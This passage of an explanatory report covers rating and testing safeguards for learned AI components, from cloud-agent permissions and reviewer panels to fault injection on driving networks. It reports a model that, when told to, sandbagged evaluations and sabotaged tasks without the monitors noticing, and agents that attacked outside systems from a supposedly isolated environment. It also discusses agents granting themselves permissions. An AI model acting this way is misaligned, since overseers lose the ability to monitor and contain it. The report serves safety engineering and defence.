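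Fixed limits work less well when the harm comes from what a text says. A chatbot that advises patients about their tablets can cause harm with one sentence, and network isolation does not prevent that. The operator could restrict the chatbot to approved answers, or have a conventional program check every dose against a table. If neither is practical, the chatbot is essential for that hazard.

Human approval must meet the same conditions as any other human fallback. He and Yu point out that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary of a change is still relying on the agent.

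### What the word "guardrail" hides

Developers commonly call all these protections guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces the paper *AI Guardrails*, suggests that the idea of guardrails may be too simple. It proposes drawing on safety engineering to develop more specific and detailed ways of controlling the risks of AI, especially general-purpose AI.

A steel guardrail on a road works the same way no matter why a car hits it. In AI, the word can mean a line in the model's instructions, a classifier that recognises some dangerous requests, or the absence of a network connection. A customer told only that a product "has guardrails" can't tell which of these it has.

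One way to be more specific is to rank the controls by strength and use several of them in layers. For an agent that might delete important files, a ranking from strongest to weakest could look like this:

1. Give the agent a copy of the files, so that nothing it deletes matters.
2. Withhold permission to delete.
3. Keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days.
4. Have a second model review each deletion.
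5. Instruct or train the agent not to delete important files.

The first three controls work whatever the agent outputs, while the last two depend on a network being right. Adding a second reviewer therefore helps less than adding a control from higher up the list. The strongest controls also restrict the agent most. For example, an agent with no permission to delete anything can't clear a full disk, so someone else has to.

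### Rating an agent that changes cloud infrastructure

Suppose an online shop rents its servers from a cloud provider and uses an agent to manage them. The agent adds servers at busy times, clears full disks, changes firewall rules and updates the order database. It has full administrator rights, and the only safeguard is a second language model that approves or rejects each change.

He and Yu describe how such an agent could go wrong while clearing a disk. It finds a backup folder named "active" and takes this to mean backups that are still being made, but the folder holds the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command to delete them is valid and within the agent's rights, so the computer carries it out. If the reviewer misreads the name the same way, nothing else prevents the loss.

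The company then replaces the administrator rights with a short list of fixed permissions. It also adds a conventional program that saves the old state before every change and restores it if the shop stops responding. The table shows the ratings for the agent and its reviewer together, before and after both measures.

| Hazard | Reviewer only | With permissions and rollback | What prevents harm in the second version |
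|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the only usable backup | Essential | Important | It has no permission to delete backups |
| It opens the customer database to the whole internet | Essential | Important | It has no permission to change that database's firewall rules |
| A wrong setting takes the shop offline | Essential | Important | Rollback restores the old setting |
| A faulty update corrupts new orders | Essential | Essential | Nothing, because rollback also removes orders placed since the last saved state |

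The last row keeps the overall rating at "essential". To change that rating, the company could have a conventional program copy every incoming order to a separate record that the agent cannot alter, so that staff can re-enter the orders after a rollback.

Rollback gets no credit in the second row, since closing the firewall again does not retrieve data that a stranger has already copied. In the third row, its value depends on how quickly it restores service. If the program checks the shop once a minute, acts after two failed checks and needs three minutes to restore the old setting, the shop is offline for about five minutes and loses some sales. A hospital that issues prescriptions through a similar system might not be able to wait that long.

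The permissions protect the shop only if the agent cannot change them. If the agent's tasks include tidying up access rights, it could give itself permission to delete backups, and every rating in the table would return to "essential". The freight yard had the same problem when the detector could shrink the scanner's protective zone.

The company also has to test the rollback, preferably on a full copy of the shop and with failures like those it will meet.

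Withholding a permission is also a stronger safeguard than writing rules about individual requests. In He and Yu's experiments, a program with fixed rules approved 34.7% of unsafe changes because it checked only the request, not the circumstances. For example, it could require a deletion request to mention a backup but could not determine whether the files to be deleted were the last backup.

### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

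The company might prefer to keep the agent's wide permissions and buy a reviewer from a different supplier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind this choice on more than 350 models. They looked at cases where two models were both wrong, using two large sets of existing answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
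|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. An excellent reviewer may therefore make fewer mistakes than a mediocre one, but those mistakes may be more like the agent's.

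Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

These shared errors directly affect how well one model can review another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, so the grader passed a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. At the average rate of agreement on Helm, a grader would pass the wrong answer on about 60 of every 100 questions that both models got wrong, compared with 33 if they chose their wrong answers at random. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company.

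The figures cover only cases in which both models failed, so they don't give the chance that an agent and its reviewer will both fail. That chance also depends on how often the same questions are hard for both models, which *Hidden Clones* measured more directly for models that answer questions about images. The figures also come from exam questions, which differ from firewall changes. Still, given these results, different brand names aren't enough evidence that an agent and its reviewer are independent.

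### A panel that certifies each change

He and Yu's proposal tries to get useful protection from models whose errors are partly shared. It works in five steps:

1. The agent submits the exact change it wants, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it observed.
2. A control program scores the possible consequences and selects two, four or seven reviewing models, with more for riskier changes.
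3. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. They work in isolation and cannot change anything themselves.
4. Each reviewer signs its vote. The control program weights the votes by past reliability, and a confident objection from certain roles blocks the change.
5. A separate gate verifies the signatures and confirms that the right reviewers voted. Only then does it allow the change.

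He and Yu tested a prototype on invented changes to cloud systems. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

If an agent proposed ten unsafe changes a week, its own review would let through about two a week, and the diverse panel would let through one roughly every 33 weeks. A panel of identical models did no better than self-review, so extra votes alone helped little.

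The comparison probably overstates the value of diversity. The third row used copies of one compact model, while the diverse panel could also draw on two of the strongest general-purpose models, so some of the gain may come from better reviewers. When He and Yu removed the diversity requirements from the full system, it approved 6.9% of unsafe changes. Giving the reviewers generic roles instead of specialised ones raised the figure to 14.8%, which suggests that having reviewers ask different questions matters a good deal.

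The 0.3%, about two approvals in 600 trials, is also less certain than it looks because the trials repeat 120 scenarios made from a small number of templates. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 120 independent scenarios would only support a claim that the rate is below 2.5%. He and Yu, who develop the system, also wrote the templates and checked the labels. They left ambiguous cases out of the main results and warn that the figures may change when suppliers update the models.

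They also simulated reviewers whose errors were more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes. At full correlation it approved 8.4%, so the agent with ten unsafe changes a week would get one approved about every eight days.

He and Yu distinguish between what the gate guarantees and what the reviewers contribute. Conventional engineering can establish that the gate blocks any change without the required votes, but nothing guarantees that the votes are right. Every reviewer is a learned component, so the panel doesn't lower the agent's rating. The panel is most useful behind fixed permissions, for changes that the agent has to be allowed to make but that are dangerous in some circumstances. Its typical delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds is short enough for this use.

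### How developers describe their own protections

The companies that build the largest models have begun to borrow methods from safety engineering. One is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any of the company's most advanced models continues reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

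According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training teaches the model to behave as its developers intend. Containment keeps it in an isolated environment, and monitoring looks for signs of misbehaviour. A member of another team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and every senior reviewer can veto the training run.

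Alignment is a property of the learned component itself, and OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on other learned components. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Containment depends least on learning, but the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is evidence that isolation cannot be assumed. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems from a supposedly isolated test environment.

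*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) draws the same conclusion and describes several layers meant to reduce dependence on any single one. During training, the models have no live internet access, and OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the models' alignment. Once a model is in use and has wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. Dependence on the model behaving well can therefore rise after deployment, even though the network is the same. An assessor should rate the two stages separately, as with the modes of a vehicle.

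Monitoring is often more effective when it includes the model's chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this text can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and answers, but that changes in training may weaken the method. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

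When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from such tests. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra scored as better aligned than Sol in its other tests.

One piece of evidence for that is a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older model. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90. If Astra gets 45 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 90%, or 100 times with the monitor now catching fewer than half. The number of flags can't distinguish these cases, so an assessor would want to test the monitor on known misbehaviour to measure how much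 it misses.

Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts are concerned about Astra's "looped" design, which runs information through the same part of the network repeatedly. They are less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read how a model reaches its decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

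Testing before release has gaps as well. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company was able to pause access, add tests and monitoring, and then restore limited use because pausing the model was safe.

### When stopping is safe for software

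If an agent stops before making a change, the computers it looks after usually carry on as they were, so stopping is a better fallback for much office software than for an aircraft in flight. The operator should be able to stop the agent by withdrawing its passwords and permissions, because a stop command works only if the agent obeys it.

The stop also has to come early enough. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30. An agent that makes a change every ten seconds could make 360 changes in that hour. This may be acceptable in a sealed test environment, where the changes affect no one outside. In the online shop, the check has to come before each dangerous change.

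Stopping an agent halfway through a change can be worse than letting it finish. If the agent is replacing a database password that five programs use, and somebody stops it after it has updated two of them, the other three can no longer reach the database. The engineers can avoid this by keeping the old password valid until all five programs have the new one. For some changes, they can instead use a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all.

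Stopping an agent cannot undo an irreversible action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting the last copy of a file. The agent should wait for approval before taking such an action, so that nothing happens if the connection is lost or the approver is absent. The operator can also delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible, for example by holding outgoing payments for an hour.

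Other people may rely on what an agent does. If an online shop's agent adds servers as customers arrive, stopping it in the morning may cause no trouble until the evening rush. The fallback therefore needs to keep part of the service going, perhaps with a simple rule that adds a server whenever the existing ones are 70% busy. Thousands of companies may also use the same model, and they would all lose their agents at once if its developer withdrew it, so each company's fallback should work without that developer's other models or staff.

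An unavailable review panel creates a similar problem, because the gate then blocks every change, including urgent repairs. He and Yu therefore keep an emergency route that lets people make changes without the panel. They require strong proof of identity, a record of every use, a limit on how often people can use the route, and a later audit. The agent must have no access to this route, or it could bypass the panel.

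## Testing the rating and keeping it true

An "important" rating is a prediction that if the learned component alone fails, something else will prevent harm. Engineers can test the prediction by fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose and watching what the system does. If the detector alone fails and the yard vehicle hits a dummy, the rating is wrong. A test without a collision supports the rating, but only for the failure and conditions the engineers tried.

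### Making the component fail

The easiest test is to disable the component during normal work. In the yard, engineers cut the detector's output while the vehicle is moving and check that it slows to 1.6 metres per second, finishes its trip and parks, as its degraded mode requires.

To test wrong outputs, testers put a small program between the detector and the driving program that replaces the detector's reports. The most important replacement is the worst output from the failure analysis, an empty list of pedestrians, sent at the normal rate while a dummy stands in the vehicle's path.

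*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) injected hallucinations into 9,661 simulated drives across a junction with crossing traffic and compared them with 8,695 drives that had only ordinary sensor error.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with ordinary sensor error |
|---|---|
| Misses a vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Sees nothing in part of its view | 4.9 times |
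| Information arrives 0.58 seconds late | 3.0 times |
| Rotates the position of every vehicle | 2.5 times |
| Reports a vehicle that isn't there | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives 0.29 seconds late | No clear change |
| Misjudges every distance by the same proportion | No clear change |

The effect of an error depended on its direction as well as its size. A 25-degree rotation to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left made no clear difference. Testers who try an error in only one direction could easily miss the dangerous one.

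Two features of the experiment are worth avoiding in a test of a rating. In the drives with persistent errors, a random draw at the start determined whether the error would occur. At a setting of 10%, about nine drives in ten had no error, so the averages understate the danger of an error that does occur. The second problem is that the closest distance to another vehicle fell by about 1.6 metres at a setting of 1%, almost as much as at 50%. Such a rare error should hardly affect the average, so something else probably differed between the two sets of drives. Control runs with the injection program switched on but changing nothing would help to show whether the program caused the difference.

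Late outputs need their own test because a simple timer may not detect them. Suppose every report from the yard vehicle's detector arrives half a second late, but ten still arrive each second. The driving program checks for a gap of 0.3 seconds between reports and never finds one. At 3.7 metres per second, the vehicle travels 1.85 metres during the delay, so the program is using outdated positions. Engineers can fix this by marking each image with the time the camera took it and rejecting reports based on images that are too old. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data and treats data that arrive too late for the perception model as missing. It also shifts the assumed positions of the sensors and flips bits in the processors. The rig runs the real driving computer in a simulated world, so the tests include the computer's actual delays.

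Engineers should also trigger the fallback directly in every operating mode, including the degraded ones, and at the hardest moments, such as when the vehicle is fully loaded on a wet slope or is changing modes. They should run these tests in a closed yard, with dummies and a separate emergency stop.

### Detection time, recoveries and false alarms

Engineers record the monitor's reaction time in each test and use both the slowest time and the average. Suppose the yard vehicle's brakes take hold after 0.36 seconds on average. At 3.7 metres per second, the vehicle then stops within 4.75 metres, inside the scanner's 5-metre zone. But if the brakes take 0.5 seconds in the slowest test, the vehicle needs 5.27 metres and would hit the dummy.

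They also record whether the system recovered, and should define recovery before the test. For the yard vehicle, recovery could mean stopping short of the dummy, staying stopped and keeping the load on the trailers; applying the brakes is not enough.

Triggering the fallback directly skips detection, so it tests only part of the protection. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous failures and the fallback then succeeds 99% of the time, the two together cover about 89% of those failures. Reporting only the 99% would imply that 1% of dangerous failures go unhandled, when about 11% do.

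Testers have to count false alarms in normal operation, with nothing injected. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that account for them. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the service lost because of the monitor. A monitor that never lets the vehicle move has a perfect safety gain, and only the availability cost shows that it is useless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures because ordinary accuracy scores treat all perception errors as equally hazardous.

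The choice of test images also affects the result. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection for landing aircraft, divides monitors into those that check whether the system is within its operating conditions, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs that the network is getting the current input wrong. A monitor of the first type could get an excellent score on a test set of only foggy images, even if the set contained no familiar images that the network misreads.

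### How many forced fallbacks are enough

If 300 forced fallbacks all succeed, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the fallback works at least 99% of the time. A fallback that worked only 99% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 independent tests.

The number of tests rises if some of them fail.

| Failures during the tests | Tests needed to claim 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
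|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| One | 46 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| Two | 61 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The engineers should choose the number of tests in advance. If they stop as soon as the results look good enough, their confidence is lower than the figure in the table. After a repair, they normally restart the count from zero.

The claim covers only the conditions of the tests. Three hundred stops on dry ground with empty trailers are no evidence about wet ground or full trailers. If the engineers divide the 300 tests equally among five operating modes, each mode gets 60, which supports a claim of only about 95% success. Testing all five modes 300 times each would take 100 hours at one test every four minutes. The tests must also differ from each other in the ways that real stops do, because repeating one stop at the same spot 300 times comes close to counting one result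 300 times.

### Corrupting two driving networks

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, injected faults into the networks themselves. A computer stores each weight as binary digits (bits), and cosmic radiation or low voltage can flip some of them. The researchers flipped two bits in a single weight, an error that common error-correcting memory can detect but not repair, then tested the damaged network in a driving simulator.

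The researchers tested two systems. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research system that drives without human help and has no safety checks. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system for more than 250 car models, and it returns control to the driver when its checks find a problem. OpenPilot's network has 5.8 million weights and billions of possible two-bit faults, too many to test. The researchers tried 1,000 random faults in each system, then concentrated on the weights that contribute most to the network's accuracy. The main tests took place on a curved road in cloudy weather.

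| System | Fault | Hazard | Accident | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | None | 0% | 0% | Not possible |
| LBC | Random weight | 5.9% | 5.9% | Not possible |
| LBC | One of the 50 most influential weights | 14% | 14% | Not possible |
| OpenPilot | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot | Random weight | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenPilot | One of the 500 most influential weights | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
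| OpenPilot | One of the 50 most influential weights | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

A hazard here means following another vehicle too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set margin at speed. In LBC, every hazard ended in an accident because nothing besides the network could intervene. LBC's network is essential by the definitions used for the yard vehicle. OpenPilot had far fewer accidents, but the paper counts returning control to the driver as successful mitigation. A real driver might be looking at a phone, so OpenPilot's accident figures are probably too low.

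In OpenPilot, faults in the more influential weights caused almost nine times as many hazards as faults in random weights, yet the system returned control to the driver slightly less often. Its checks caught many faults that made the planned route impossible to follow, but they could miss a route that was wrong but plausible. A coverage figure based on random faults would therefore have been too optimistic for faults in the more influential weights.

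The researchers also tested a repair method called Ranger in LBC. Ranger records the normal range of values inside the network during fault-free runs and trims any value outside it. In four damaged networks studied closely, it reduced accidents from 100% to zero when the fault was in layer 10 or 30, but left them at 100% for layer 37 and reduced them only from 85% to 78% for layer 38. An engineer who tested only the early layers would therefore have wrongly concluded that Ranger solved the problem. Layers 37 and 38 are close to the output, so a value trimmed by Ranger can still reach the controller and be wrong enough to steer the car into a wall.

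### What injected faults leave out

These experiments show what happens after a weight is damaged, but they do not measure how often an undamaged network misses a pedestrian. Injected faults also do not show what share of real misses the scanner would catch, because injecting an empty list on a clear morning tests the scanner only in clear weather.

Real errors also tend to come in runs. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates missed detections with a probability that depends on whether the system missed the object a moment earlier. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in five given consecutive images would be one in 100,000. If each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. An injection program that drops images independently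 would hardly ever produce the half-second gap that the brakes must handle.

Error rates also vary with distance and conditions. *CoPEM* (2022) assigns different error rates to different parts of a car's surroundings, for example with more missed objects farther away. Engineers can make their tests more realistic by replaying misses recorded on the vehicle itself, but they can replay only the misses they know about.

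### Attackers choose the worst input

An average failure rate is a useful guide only if difficult inputs arrive by chance. But an attacker looks for an input that the component misses and uses it at the worst moment, so a miss rate of one in a thousand offers no protection against an attack.

In simulations of OpenPilot, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*) found that chosen faults caused far more hazards than random ones. Random bit flips at random times led to a dangerously short following distance in 0.5% of runs and to leaving the lane in 1%, and the car left its lane just as often without any fault. When they chose both the bits and the moment, these figures rose to 42% and 76%, and 85.5% of runs ended in an accident. Faults that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after an average of 1.3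 seconds, about half the average takeover time in the studies of human drivers.

An attacker may want to defeat only the learned component. If the rating is right, the rest of the system still prevents harm, though with a smaller safety margin. In the earlier example, the yard vehicle with a working scanner has one accident in 50,000 hours. If an attacker blinds the detector completely and the scanner's coverage stays at 99%, the vehicle has one every 50 hours. That estimate is optimistic, because the attacker can wait for a moment when the scanner can't stop the vehicle in time.

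An attack is more serious if it can defeat both the component and its monitor. Zhao and colleagues found that corrupting OpenPilot's network could also delay or suppress its hazard warnings, and Nascimento and colleagues cite attacks designed to cause collisions by fooling a system that combines several sensors. The assessor should look for any single point of access that reaches both layers. In the yard, this could be a maintenance password that lets someone replace the detector's software and shrink the scanner's protective zone. If such a point of access exists, the detector and scanner are not independent against an attacker, even if they rarely fail together by accident.

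The third possibility is to leave the component alone and trigger the fallback. In 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel protested the expansion of robotaxi services by placing traffic cones on the cars' hoods, and demonstrated this in a TikTok video (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The cars stopped because they treated cones as a sure sign of an emergency, according to Mission Local. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) describes dozens of such incidents over a few months and reports that a car would stay where it was until somebody removed the cone.

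The cars' response was cautious, and stopping for a cone is often right. But anyone could easily trigger it, and the car could not start moving again without help. Stopped cars can also hold up emergency services, as they did in the city's later power cut. Making the fallback harder to trigger could cause the car to ignore a real emergency, whereas sending someone quickly to restart it doesn't weaken the fallback's protection. Designers can also limit how many vehicles one person can stop.

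### How a rating goes out of date

A correct rating can become wrong even if the learned component stays the same. Suppose the yard starts using heavier trailers, which reduce the vehicle's braking from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared. At 3.7 metres per second, the vehicle now needs 5.76 metres to stop, more than the scanner's zone allows, so the detector is essential again. Raising the speed limit has the same effect.

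Retraining does not change the rating if the output format, its use and the independent protection stay the same, because the failure analysis already assumed the worst possible output. Retraining can still change the coverage, as Terrosi and colleagues found in their driving simulations, and with it the number of accidents. Adelard warns that it can also introduce new errors with no apparent connection to the change made, so engineers have to measure coverage again even after a small update.

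The surroundings can change as well. An operator who extends the vehicle's working hours into the night exposes it to conditions that may be rare in its training data. Adelard also mentions slower changes, such as a sensor that gradually degrades. Developers can prepare for such changes by training on a wider range of data, but this usually makes the system somewhat less accurate under today's conditions. Operators may not notice that performance has declined, because their trust comes from the period when the system worked well.

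When a learned component works well, its fallback can also be lost while the documentation still lists it. If the detector improves until the scanner hardly ever has to act, a manager may see the scanner as an expensive source of needless stops and decline to replace it when it breaks. In a plant, the old control logic may be lost when spare parts run out or the last engineer who understands it retires, and operators who used to run the plant by hand lose the skill.

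*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a gradual version of this, which aviation engineers call practical drift. People make small compromises between safety and performance that seem harmless at first. The safety margin shrinks too slowly for anyone to notice, and the system appears safe until a serious incident.

### Records that reveal a change

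The operator can detect some of this by recording every fallback activation, near miss and manual takeover. Each entry should include the time, place, speed, load, software version, trigger and response time. If a vehicle's typical stopping distance rises from 4.6 to 4.9 metres over a year, brake wear is reducing the safety margin even though every stop succeeded. The operator should also log each change to the scanner's settings and each time someone switches it off.

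These records can supply the evidence about natural errors that fault injection cannot. Whenever the scanner stops the vehicle for a person the detector did not report, the operator has found a real miss. At the rates assumed earlier, a fleet of fifty vehicles would produce about 400 such cases a year, so in nine months it could collect the 300 needed to check a claim of 99% coverage. However, if coverage were exactly 99%, about three of the 300 misses would end in an accident, so this evidence cannot replace testing before the vehicles go into service. Retraining the detector during those months would also mix the results of two versions.

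The same fleet would average about 33 misses a month. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a month with 60, so the operator should look for a cause. A sharp fall also needs an explanation, because either the detector may have improved or the scanner may have stopped responding. Only a forced test can reliably tell which.

Some changes should lead to a new assessment before anything goes wrong.

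| Change | What it can do | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or a supplier's update to the model | Change which errors occur | Coverage tests, and the failure analysis if the output or its use has changed |
| New places, hours, weather or traffic | Create hazards or conditions that the protection does not cover | Hazard list, and fallback tests in the new conditions |
| Higher speed, heavier loads or weaker brakes | Leave too little time to stop | Stopping calculation and forced stops |
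| Removing, replacing or adjusting an older system | Remove the only independent protection | The whole failure analysis |
| Fewer or less practised operators | Leave nobody able to take over | Timed, unannounced drills |
| An accident, near miss or unexplained trend | Reveal a wrong assumption | The analysis of every hazard that relies on that assumption |

Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for justifying such changes. It separates the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and also covers whether the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The separation is useful because a well-tested detector can still cause harm if the update reaches only half the fleet or resets the speed governor to its factory value.

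The operator should name one person who can suspend a rating and who isn't responsible for delivery times. Until the new assessment is finished, the vehicle stays parked unless it can still operate safely in its previous configuration and within its previous limits.
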